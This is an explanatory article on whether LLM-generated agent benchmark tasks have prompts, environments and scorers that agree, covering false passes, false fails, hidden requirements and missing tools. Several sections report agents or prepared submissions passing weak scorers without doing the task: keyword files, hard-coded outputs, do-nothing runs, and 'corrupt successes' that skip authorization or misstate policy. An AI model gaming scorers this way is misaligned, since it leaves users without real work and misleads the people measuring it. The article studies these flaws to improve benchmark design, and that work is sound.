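# Coherence of LLM-generated benchmark tasks: whether the prompt, the resources and the scorer measure the same thing

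## The parts of a benchmark task and what it means for them to agree

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act over many steps, such as by running commands, opening files, querying a database or sending a message. An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for agents, each with an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. In SWE-bench, agents fix reported bugs in real software projects; in τ-bench, they serve simulated airline and shop customers; and in Terminal-Bench, they work on a computer's command line.

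Companies and researchers use benchmark scores to decide which changes to a model count as progress. They also train new models on tasks of the same form, with the score as the reward, and this training needs far more tasks than people can write. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a whole firm, took roughly 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) lists an automatic pipeline that produced 264,200 tasks. Language models therefore now write many tasks from end to end, including the scorer that determines whether an agent has succeeded.

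Coherence here means that the parts of a task agree on what counts as doing it, not that the text reads smoothly. A task can look complete even when the instruction describes one job and the check tests for another.

### What a task consists of

The prompt is the instruction that the agent receives. The resources are the tools, files, data and permissions it has while it works. The scorer, including its settings, turns an attempt into a score. It can be a test script, a string comparison or a rubric that another model applies. Most tasks also come with a reference solution, a stored attempt meant to show that the task is possible and that doing it earns full marks.

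Terminal-Bench 2.0 and several newer benchmarks use the Harbor format, in which a task is a folder of files. Harbor's *Overview* shows the folder's layout, and its *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains what goes where.

| Part | Where it sits in the folder | What happens to it during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | `instruction.md` | The agent reads it |
| Resources | `environment/`, often a Dockerfile (a recipe for building a sealed-off virtual computer, or container), with limits on processors, memory and time in `task.toml` | The agent works inside the container |
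| Reference solution | `solution/solve.sh` | A special "oracle" agent copies it in and executes it |
| Scorer | `tests/test.sh`, with its own time limit in `task.toml` | Harbor copies it in and runs it |

The test script has to write a number to a file called `reward.txt`. Usually it runs a batch of tests and writes 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The format specifies where the number goes but not what it must depend on. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) states that the agent under test sees only the prompt and the container. The agent cannot look up what the scorer checks, so it has to rely on the prompt.

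Benchmarks for customer-service agents divide the material differently. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) describes such a task as a user scenario, a statement of the behaviour expected from the agent and a starting state for the database. All tasks in a domain share a set of tools and a policy document, which contains rules such as which tickets a customer may change. The agent must follow the policy as well as the user's request, so the policy counts as part of the prompt for checking agreement.

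### Agreement between three sets

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of an attempt as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Where a task asks a question, the agent's final answer belongs to the outcome too. Three sets of outcomes then describe a task:

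- I, the outcomes that satisfy the prompt;
- S, the outcomes that the scorer accepts;
- F, the outcomes that an agent could reach with the resources provided.

The set I usually has many members. Rana and Ivanov give an example from ERP-Bench, their benchmark of 300 tasks in business software. Two customers each order 10 units of a product, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent may buy from either supplier and may give the 5 units in stock to either customer. A scorer that accepted only one of these end states would reject correct work.

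F depends on the resources, not on the agent's skill. A proof that no current model can find is still in F if pen and paper are enough to produce it. Limits on time and memory also count. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised its tasks and reported that eight of them had budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

A task is coherent when I ∩ F = S ∩ F and this intersection is not empty. This means that, among the outcomes the agent could bring about, the scorer accepts exactly those the prompt requests, and there is at least one. Disagreement between I and S outside F is harmless because the agent cannot produce those outcomes. It can become harmful when someone adds a tool or an internet connection, because F then grows and may include outcomes that nobody had compared with the prompt.

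S and I can differ in two ways. If a reachable outcome is in S but not in I, the scorer accepts something that nobody requested, and an attempt that ends there is a false pass. If a reachable outcome is in I but not in S, an agent can follow the prompt and still score zero, which is a false fail. Terminal-Bench found a false fail in a task called query-optimize, where the prompt specified a PostgreSQL query but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect.

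In the remaining failure, I ∩ F is empty, so the agent can reach nothing that the prompt requests. The definition has to exclude this case separately, because if S ∩ F is also empty, the two sets agree trivially and a task on which every agent scores zero would count as coherent.

A reference solution that earns full marks shows only that S and F have at least one member in common. It doesn't test the rest of either set, and checking whether the solution is also in I requires comparing it with the prompt.

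Other papers set similar conditions. *PhoneWorld* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, requires that goals, executable paths and success conditions agree, and these nearly match the prompt, resources and scorer. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls a task valid if software can check its success and if the stored correct end state is achievable and faithful to the request. This condition is weaker because it covers only one outcome and doesn't specify how the scorer should treat the others.

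The boundary of the set I can also be unclear. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can accept exactly the correct outputs when correctness varies with the evaluator. An ambiguous prompt creates this problem for a scorer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. If they would not, the prompt needs revision before anyone can tell whether the scorer fits it.

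### A worked example

Suppose a task's prompt asks the agent to find the region in sales.csv whose revenue fell most and email the figure to the manager. The agent has a file reader and a file writer but no email tool. The scorer gives full marks if a file named report.txt contains the word "region".

The set I contains the outcomes in which the manager has received an email with the right figure. The set F contains the outcomes an agent can bring about by reading and writing files. Reading and writing files can't send an email, so I ∩ F is empty and the task is impossible as stated.

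The task is still very easy to pass. An agent can get full marks without opening sales.csv by writing the single word "region" into report.txt. Copying sales.csv to report.txt also works if the spreadsheet has a column headed "region". The scorer checks for the file and the word as proxies for the requested result, and since no reachable outcome satisfies the prompt, every pass on this task is a false pass. An agent that works out the correct figure, notices that it cannot send email and reports this plainly gets zero. That is not strictly a false fail, because the email never went out, but this agent still scores lower than one that did none of the work.

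Suppose someone adds the missing tool. I ∩ F is no longer empty, so the task is possible, but it is still not coherent. An agent that emails the right figure without writing report.txt scores zero, a false fail that could not occur while the task was impossible. The file is a hidden requirement, a condition that the scorer enforces but neither the prompt nor the resources reveal. To make the task coherent, the scorer has to check that the figure in the manager's inbox is correct.

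| Version of the task | Requested outcome reachable? | False pass possible? | False fail possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | No | Yes, every pass is one | No, since nothing requested is reachable |
| Email tool added | Yes | Yes | Yes, a correct email without report.txt |
| Email tool added, scorer checks the inbox for the figure | Yes | No | No, if the prompt has one reading |

The proviso in the last cell matters because a scorer with one stored number will fail an agent that chose another defensible reading. For example, if revenue fell from 900,000 to 700,000 in the North and from 200,000 to 100,000 in the South, the North lost more money but the South lost a larger share. "The figure" might also mean either the size of the drop or the revenue that remains.

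### When the route matters as well as the outcome

Suppose the repaired task's folder also contains a colleague's finished analysis, with the answer in the first line. The agent copies the number, emails it and passes. The manager has the right figure, so the outcome lies in I, S and F. By the definition above, nothing is wrong, even though the agent skipped the work.

In this case, we have to judge the whole run, meaning everything the agent did along the way, and not only the end state. Two runs can end in the same state even though only one of them counts as doing the task, and a scorer that receives only the final state must give both the same score. *Veritas* (2026), which covers writing verifiers automatically, therefore keeps the record of the agent's actions separate from the initial and final states, and has each benchmark declare which of these the verifier will receive.

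Sometimes the rules given to the agent also restrict how it may reach the end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) defines a "corrupt success" as a run in which the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks a required procedure, for instance by skipping an authorization step or misstating the policy to the customer. It classifies 27–78% of three models' reported successes on τ-bench as corrupt. The exact range deserves some caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models evaluated, but even the lower end is large. In these cases the scorer disagrees with the instructions if the policy is counted as part of them.

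In other tasks, no instruction forbids the shortcut. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents build engineering software from a specification, including a fluid-flow simulator. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and solve equations across it. One 134-line submission had no grid. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and hard-coded a graded diagnostic to zero. It passed every check after the auditors renamed one output field, with no change to its calculations. The three strongest models wrote real solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines, but the task did not require them to. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about what the scores proved and concluded that the task tests whether a program works against a given interface, not whether an agent can solve the equations.

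A scorer should check the steps an agent took only when the prompt or policy prescribes a procedure. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and a scorer that requires a fixed sequence of steps wrongly fails them. If neither the prompt nor the policy prescribes a procedure, the problem is with what the benchmark claims to measure.

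### Validity, difficulty and realism

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose checklist many later papers cite, separates two kinds of validity. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the scorer indicates success at the task. False passes and false fails violate it. Task validity means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. Impossible tasks violate it, and so do shortcuts like the colleague's analysis. The line between the two is not always sharp. When an agent passes τ-bench tasks by returning nothing, Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity, while Rana and Ivanov describe it as a verifier that accepts empty responses.

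Rana and Ivanov also coined the term artifact drift for one way a task loses coherence. When its prompt, resources, reference solution and scorer are created separately, they end up describing slightly different versions of the task. The Anchor pipeline tries to prevent this by deriving every part from a single specification. A finished task can be incoherent even without drift, for example when one author writes all the parts in one sitting but misunderstands the tools.

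A task's difficulty is separate from its coherence, but the two are easy to confuse in a table of results because a false fail lowers scores just as a hard problem does. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a frontier model fails in every one of many trials is more often broken than too hard for the model. A coherent task can also be trivial. Huang and colleagues measured how few turns of interaction command-line tasks need, and found that 94% of the solved tasks from four automatically generated collections passed within three turns.

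Realism doesn't guarantee coherence either. The sales task is badly incoherent even though it resembles ordinary office work, and an artificial puzzle with one checkable answer may be perfectly coherent. Rana and Ivanov suspect that the two goals conflict, since designers who want easy verification tend to constrain a task until there is only one way to complete it.

Coherence is narrower than construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is named for. Social scientists call an ability such as reasoning a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that we can't measure a construct directly, as we can a person's height, and have to infer it from indicators. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task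 and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Coherence concerns only the link between the task and the metric, while construct validity covers the whole chain up to the phenomenon.

A coherent task can therefore measure the wrong ability. Bean and colleagues mention exams taken without a calculator, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. The question and answer key may agree completely, but a high score would still not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, if the sales task, with its email tool and corrected scorer, were in a benchmark named for commercial judgement, passing it would show only that an agent can read a table, subtract and send a message.

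## Scorers that can be satisfied without doing the task

The scorer in the sales.csv task checked for a file and a word because a script can find those easily. Published benchmarks also check for something easy to detect instead of whether the task was done, though usually less visibly, and Zhu and colleagues measured how this affects scores in several well-known ones. They started from benchmarks that eight large AI companies had used for their models between January 2024 and March 2025, added award-winning academic ones, and kept 17 that test agents. They then compiled a checklist on task validity, outcome validity and reporting, drawing on the known flaws of these benchmarks, advice on software testing and their own experience.

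Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks with public code. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench cover programming, databases and machine learning. Cybench covers security, GAIA covers general assistance, and τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld place agents in simulated businesses, websites and desktops. Each benchmark earned one point for every item it satisfied. Where an item exposed a flaw, they ran experiments to measure how much the flaw changed scores.

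Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity and all ten in reporting. The marks for individual items are rough. For example, SWE-bench Verified gets its point for checked test cases even though the accompanying note says its paper mentions no checking. The experiments are better evidence because they show agents, or deliberately useless programs run in their place, getting points they had not earned.

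### Keywords and log entries

In CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues repaired as a case study, agents attack web applications with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent adds a delay command to a database query and infers hidden data from how long the reply takes. The original scorer searched the database log for this command, which appears there whether or not the database executes it, so attacks that achieved nothing could pass. This check alone inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

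Scorers for written answers often search the reply for a stored string. Even when the prompt calls for one fact, a reply that contains everything passes because it includes that fact. In τ-bench, this weakness affects 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks.

Replacing the string search with a language model can introduce a different mistake. A WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judging model accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose stored answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues put WebArena's overestimate at 1.4–5.2%, far below CVE-Bench's.

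Success checks in robot simulators also rely on proxies, such as an object's position. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an automated audit moved a simulated robot into states where the success check might be wrong. In one state, the robot was still holding a mouse in the air, but the check returned success. A vision model reviewed the images and classified the task as not done.

### Reports graded against themselves

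Some scorers grade only the agent's account of its work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, which three of them had helped to build. The agent must fetch trade records page by page from a mock service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a short description and a log. The scorer, a script, awards up to 100 points across six categories.

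Zhang and colleagues ran this script on three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 correct records. One had no records, one had 2,345 invented records, and one had the correct ones. Each came with a tidy log and a description whose row count matched the submission.

| Category | Maximum | No records | Invented records | Correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
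| Completeness | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Efficiency | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Data quality | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Observability | 10 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 100 | 64.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

"Correctness" compares the number of submitted rows with the number the agent declares. "Robustness" gives credit for a log entry about a retry, even if the retry retrieved nothing. No category compares the submitted values with the true records, although the program that creates the task can regenerate those records. Correct records submitted with a contradictory description lost about 40 points.

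On the published leaderboard, two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5, and a rule-based script with no language model got 96.8. The rubric is only part of the explanation for these similar scores. The benchmark also runs every model inside a scaffold, fixed software that here handled retries, paging, duplicates and submission by itself. When Zhang and colleagues ran seven models in this scaffold on one task, all seven submitted identical data, so they scored equally even when their data was compared with the true records.

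The rubric's own effect became visible once the models had to do these steps themselves. Llama-3.3-70B then scored 0.523 out of 1 on the rubric for submissions with no correct records. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both made perfect submissions but scored 0.768 and 0.948, respectively. The scores separated the models properly only when Zhang and colleagues replaced both the scaffold and the rubric.

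The rubric also produced a misleading research result. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that steadily rising difficulty would hurt agents more than constant difficulty with the same average. GPT-5's runs confirmed this under the rubric, with a small difference of 0.011, but showed practically no difference when scored against the true records.

Scorers that can be satisfied without doing the task seem to be rare among established benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues classified the main scorers of nine benchmarks and found that only ComtradeBench's grades form and self-description. Six mostly check outcomes, one compares function calls with a specification, and ToolBench's uses a language model with no stored answer to compare against. They tested four scorers with prepared submissions but only read the code of the other five, so they may have missed subtler faults in those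 five.

### Tests that miss the requested behaviour

Programming benchmarks run the submitted code, which checks the work more closely than counting rows does, but a test covers only the cases its writer thought of. One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. In the test data, x and y are missing from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. A table with a gap only in y would trigger that error, but the test contains no such table, so the patch passed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches passed without resolving the issue on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

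KernelBench tasks require fast, correct programs for graphics processors, called kernels. The scorer compares each kernel's output with that of a reference implementation on random numbers. The size and memory layout of the data never change, so a kernel that works only for that size and layout passes. For some functions, random inputs are almost useless as a test. One task is to compute the average of a softmax, which turns a list of n numbers into shares that add up to one. That average is always 1/n, so a kernel can pass by returning 1/n without computing the softmax.

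Zhu and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, look for flaws in sampled kernels and write a test for each flaw it suspected. They verified these tests by hand and ran them on a large published set of kernels. They found that the original checks had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

A test suite can be so weak that a function with an empty body passes it. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) inspected the Java half of CoderEval, which consists of 230 functions from open-source projects that a model has to write from a description. They first discarded 20 tasks whose stored solution failed the task's own tests. Of the remaining 210, 9 accepted an empty function body, and 17 more accepted a function that only returned a default value such as zero or null. In these 26 tasks (12%), no test depended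 on the function doing what its description says. They found no such task among 544 short exercises from the Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks.

A scorer can also leave out just one of the prompt's requirements. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, gives an example of the kind of fault its reviewers look for. A prompt asks for the shortest walking route, but the scorer checks only the waypoints, so a driving route through the same points would earn credit. The paper doesn't present this example as a defect in a released task.

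An incomplete check distorts measurement, and it can also affect what a model learns when the tasks are used for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that such checks could reward partial solutions in its command-line tasks and so reinforce work that doesn't meet the requirements. The model's developers had an agent try to get full reward with wrong or insufficient work, and they removed every task on which it succeeded.

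### Start states that already pass

In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a cancelled flight. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the correct final state is the initial state. The scorer checks that the database ends in that state and, in these tasks, requires no particular text in the reply, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

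An agent that stops immediately therefore passes without looking at the ticket or answering the customer. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, on which an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

τ-bench also reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts, to measure reliability. An agent that passes some tasks only sometimes scores lower as k grows, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% for every k, so repeating the trials favors the do-nothing agent.

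Zhang and colleagues tested the same scorer and classified it as one that checks real outcomes. When they altered one database entry in a successful run, the score fell from 1 to 0. They found that an empty run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks (4%). Comparing databases works well when the agent has to change something, but when the right result is no change, the scorer would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

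Tasks that don't involve a refusal can also start in a finished state. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the video game Minecraft, checks the state of the game before it asks the agent for an action, and a stage passes with zero steps if all its conditions already hold. If a pickaxe is already in the inventory, this is a false pass when the prompt tells the agent to make one, but a valid pass when the prompt only requires the agent to have one.

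Tasks that start out solved may be less common than tasks with weak checks on the final state. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which builds browser tasks from screen recordings, tested its own tasks and those of a baseline method. No task from either method started out solved, but 17 of the 24 baseline tasks built with Claude Haiku 5.5 did not work, mainly because their checks failed to detect a wrong result. A sample of 24 tasks from one setup is weak evidence of how often the two faults occur elsewhere.

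### Who wrote the tasks

The benchmarks with the flaws above were built in quite different ways. "Written by people" can mean that someone designed the whole task, or only that researchers collected existing code and its tests.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks and checks |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | People: bug reports and hand-written tests from software projects, vetted by hand |
| CoderEval | People: functions from open-source projects |
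| WebArena | People: two annotators supplied the stored answers |
| τ-bench | People verified the stored end states by hand; who wrote each task is less clear |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | Mostly people: trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, including the scoring functions |
| ComtradeBench | A program that generates tasks and data from a random seed, with a fixed scoring script |
| Baseline tasks in *Screen2Bench* | A language model |
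| Synthetic tasks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* | An automatic pipeline |

A single benchmark can also mix human and machine work. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, a coding agent drafts the tests that exercise the scoring rules, and two people then complete each task. Its developers also had a language model propose tasks, but found that some proposals overlooked valid solutions or risked giving unearned credit, and now use the model only for ideas. The table can't be used to compare error rates, because researchers chose these benchmarks for different reasons and searched them for errors with different methods.

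### What false passes do to scores

Suppose that a share q of the tasks in a benchmark passes regardless of what the agent does. Let p be the agent's true ability, meaning the share of tasks it would pass if the scorer were always right. The agent gets q for free and earns a share p of the remaining 1 − q, so its observed score s is

s = q + (1 − q)p.

Doing nothing passes a share q = 0.38 of τ-bench's airline tasks. If two agents pass all of those tasks, one that solves p = 0.4 of the rest scores 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.4 ≈ 0.63, and one that solves p = 0.6 scores 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.6 ≈ 0.75. The true gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.12. In general, the gap between two agents shrinks by the factor 1 − q because only that share of the tasks distinguishes them, so a benchmark of 100 tasks with q = 0.38 effectively has 62.

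The inflation is s − p = q(1 − p), which is largest for weak agents. At q = 0.38, an agent that can't do any of the tasks (p = 0) gains 38 points, one with p = 0.4 gains 23, and a perfect agent gains none. False passes of this kind make weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are.

The formula rests on three assumptions: every agent passes all the flawed tasks, the scorer is right on all the others, and the flawed tasks are as hard as the rest, so p is the same in both groups.

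τ-bench violates the first of these. By the formula, no agent could score below 0.38, yet the GPT-4o agent scored 0.35. An agent that acts can grant a forbidden refund and fail a task that an idle agent passes. If r is the agent's pass rate on the flawed tasks, the score becomes s = qr + (1 − q)p, where p is now its pass rate on the ordinary tasks. A score of 0.35 is then compatible with any p from 0, if the agent passed 92% of the flawed tasks, to 0.56, if it passed none of them. To narrow this range, a benchmark has to report the two groups separately.

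Other benchmarks break the second assumption, because their scorers both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In BIRD, where agents turn questions into database queries, 11.65% of the stored queries in a sample of 500 were wrong. Zhu and colleagues corrected the leaderboard by assuming that a wrong stored query reverses the verdict. The leading system's score changed from 74.9% to a range of 66.8–71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. Their assumption is crude, since an agent's wrong query can also fail to match a wrong stored one, and the verdict is then correct.

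An audit that can remove the shortcut and rerun the task can measure score inflation directly. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In their paired comparisons, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These figures are much higher than the average across a benchmark would be, because they come from cases where the team had already found a shortcut, such as a published solution.

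When every agent gets the same share of false passes, the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking doesn't change. Rankings change when some agents benefit more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, about 24% of leaderboard positions changed after researchers corrected the tests, but the faulty tests did not necessarily favour particular agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighbours in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the error in the tests, and that correcting the tests reordered them no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did.

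## Hidden requirements, missing tools and leaked answers

False passes raise scores, and so does an answer left among the agent's files, even though the agent's final result may be correct in that case. A requirement that appears only in the scorer lowers scores, as does a missing tool if the scorer checks the outcome properly.

### Requirements that only the scorer contains

In the sales.csv task, the file report.txt was a hidden requirement. Real tasks made from finished work often have hidden requirements. A change to a program contains many small decisions, and its title and summary mention only some of them. A scorer that compares new work with the original change may then require the agent to have made the same decisions.

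*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding tasks this way. The agent receives the title and summary of a change that Meta's engineers have already merged, and starts from the code as it was before that change. Five groups of developers had no recorded tests to grade with, so GPT-5.5 compared the agent's patch with the merged one and scored it from 0 to 100, with a pass mark between 60 and 80.

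Three engineers then reviewed 30 of the roughly 600 tasks, one engineer per task. Two models had attempted each task, and two attempts produced nothing to grade, which left 58 verdicts. The engineers rated 40 of these correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were failing grades on tasks whose descriptions omitted details of the merged change, such as the allowed values of a setting or the priority of an item. Most of the arguable verdicts had the same cause.

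The sample is small, and 5 in 58 may be an underestimate. The engineers saw the grader's reasoning before they judged its verdict, which could have made them more likely to agree.

The system's automatic checks are poorly suited to catching this fault. They require a stronger model to pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than a weaker one, and every model's pass rate to lie between 10% and 85%. Hidden requirements that make some tasks impossible to pass would lower every model's pass rate by the same proportion. If 10% of tasks were impossible, pass rates of 64% and 48% would drop to about 58% and 43%. The stronger model would still lead by about 14 points, so the benchmark would meet both conditions.

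Grading the merged patch doesn't reveal hidden requirements either, because that patch contains exactly the details that the description leaves out. The grader passed it every time on 142 tasks. A grader that judges patches against the description alone can't enforce details from the merged patch, but it also hardly separates the models. When Shahidi and colleagues tried this, the four models' pass rates rose from 64–73% to 90–100%.

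A prompt that contradicts itself can also hide a requirement. For *Self-Building Benchmarks* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had language models write job exams. One exam for fundraising analysts shows an answer format with one set of field names, then a second format whose field names begin with question numbers. The scoring script accepts only the second set, so a candidate who follows the first format fails even if every answer is right.

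### Hidden requirements and professional expectations

A scorer may check conditions that are too obvious to state, such as that a requested spreadsheet must open, without imposing a hidden requirement. A benchmark may also keep its test cases secret. *Relic* (2026) separates hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification says that a program must read all valid JSON files, a valid JSON file the agent has never seen is a fair test. If the specification names only JSON and CSV, a test with a YAML file adds a requirement. Likewise, a request for an error log doesn't justify a scorer that accepts only one exact wording.

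*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, sorts conditions by how the prompt supports them. Explicit requirements appear in the prompt. Authors leave out implicit requirements because they expect any reader to infer them. Incidental behaviour is something the original solution happens to do that other solutions don't have to reproduce. Implicit requirements are the difficult ones, because authors can overestimate what a reader will infer. Agents' attempts don't settle whether a requirement can be inferred, because many agents may skip one that is clear.

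A stricter rule comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkBorne*, a system that generates command-line tasks for training. Its instructions to the generator allow a scoring condition only if it follows from one of three things:

- an explicit request from the user;
- a specification or compatibility requirement that the agent can see;
- what the result needs in order to be correct and usable.

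The scorer must accept any approach that satisfies the request. If the scorer checks a condition that the prompt doesn't support, the generator must remove that condition from the scorer rather than justify it by adding it to the prompt.

Two tasks from SkillGenBench illustrate this rule. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark to test whether a model can turn a code repository or a long document into a "skill", a package of written instructions that another agent can follow. In one task, the agent uses a software library to make a photograph look like an animated film. The library stores colours in the order blue, green, red instead of the usual red, green, blue, and an agent that overlooks this will swap warm and cool tones. Requiring the agent to handle the colour order is fair because the prompt asks for correct colours,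 the repository contains functions for the conversion, and nobody would want the swapped image.

The other task asks for word and line counts for each page of a PDF. The reference solution counts words with a particular library function, and an agent that splits the text at spaces gets different numbers. The line count depends on a layout setting. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues treat these choices as knowledge that a good skill should supply. But as they summarise the task, the prompt doesn't define a word or a line, and a user could reasonably accept either count. Unless the library's documentation settles the definition, the scorer enforces its author's arbitrary choice.

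A fair requirement can still be very hard to satisfy. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), agents must understand hardware designs they did not create. On one task, 26 of 29 failed runs missed at least one of ten planted faults, while only 4 rejected the correct design. The specification and the design's structure contain the behaviour the agents missed, but random testing rarely triggers it.

Some benchmark developers now check for hidden requirements during construction. In *BackendForge* (2026), one agent writes harder tests, and a second reviews those that the current reference program fails, since such a test may have exposed a real bug or may demand something the prompt never asked for. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) has three models from different families judge whether a specification tells a competent engineer all the behaviour that the hidden tests require, without dictating how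 to write the code. A specification is kept only if all three agree that it does. Of the 4,404 specifications in the benchmark, 575 passed this review although no agent had solved them without seeing the tests. However, the reviewers had seen the tests, so they may have read details into a specification that someone who hadn't seen the tests would miss.

### Comparing implied actions with supplied resources

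Finding a missing resource requires a different comparison, between the prompt and what the agent has to work with. One can go through the prompt and list every action that the requested outcome implies, including those the prompt doesn't mention. For each action, one then writes down what it needs: information, a tool, permission to use the tool, and enough time. The last step is to look for each of these in the task's environment. For the original sales.csv task, the list looks like this:

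| Implied action | What it needs | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the revenue figures | sales.csv and a file reader | Yes |
| Find the region with the largest fall | Revenue by region for at least two periods | Only if the file contains both |
| Identify the manager | An email address or a contact list | No |
| Send the figure | An email tool and permission to send | No |

The prompt mentions neither the address nor the earlier period, so a quick reading could miss both. Someone has to open sales.csv to check that it covers two periods, because the file's name doesn't show this. The comparison should also use the agent's own container, since a program installed on the computer where the task was written may be missing from that container.

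The Brookings exam generator makes part of this comparison before it writes an exam. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler took 2,058 tasks in 123 occupations from a US Department of Labor database and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what a practical exam for each task would need. The model listed materials (the files that form part of the exam, such as text, data or images) separately from tools (the software that a candidate uses). A task can supply one without the other, such as a table of sales but no spreadsheet program.

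They then kept only tasks that an exam could test with text and data but no tools, which left 149 tasks (7%). This avoids most missing tools but leaves out most of the work.

The result depends on how human tools are mapped to a model's tools. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler mapped a code environment to a command line and Python, and an email client to a web browser. They mapped spreadsheet software, which Claude had listed for about three quarters of the business and management tasks, to no tool. One of the resulting exams, for online merchants, covers calculating revenue and expenses "using financial accounting or spreadsheet software". Models averaged 12.9% on it, and the researchers name the text-only format as a possible reason. The exam is still possible because a model can do arithmetic in its answer, but the score is weak evidence of how well a model uses a spreadsheet. The format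 can't fully explain the low score, since models averaged 81.0% on another exam for online merchants, about subtotals, taxes and shipping costs.

The generator also checks each finished exam, but for only two kinds of missing material: images that the text describes but doesn't include, and websites that don't exist. It found no missing images, but 6% of the business exams written by Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on invented websites.

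An agent's complaint that something is missing is weak evidence by itself. GPT-4o often replied that it had no access to the exam's files. In the cases they inspected, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler found the files in the prompt, but they could not rule out that some other exams lacked the files.

### Which ways of building tasks fit prompt and environment together

Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of generating a task. An instruction-first method writes the prompt and then creates files to suit it. An input-only method collects real files from the web and then writes a prompt about them. The third method, WorkBorne, selects some files to work from and others that show what a finished result could look like. It infers what work would connect them and writes the prompt, environment and scoring rubric together.

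Two reviewers rated 50 tasks from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. The tasks came in matched sets of three that tested the same skill, and the reviewers did not know which method produced which task.

| Method | Prompt and environment fit | Realism of the files | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-first | 4.08 | 2.84 | 2.61 |
| Input-only | 3.71 | 4.17 | 2.94 |
| WorkBorne | 4.35 | 4.46 | 4.21 |

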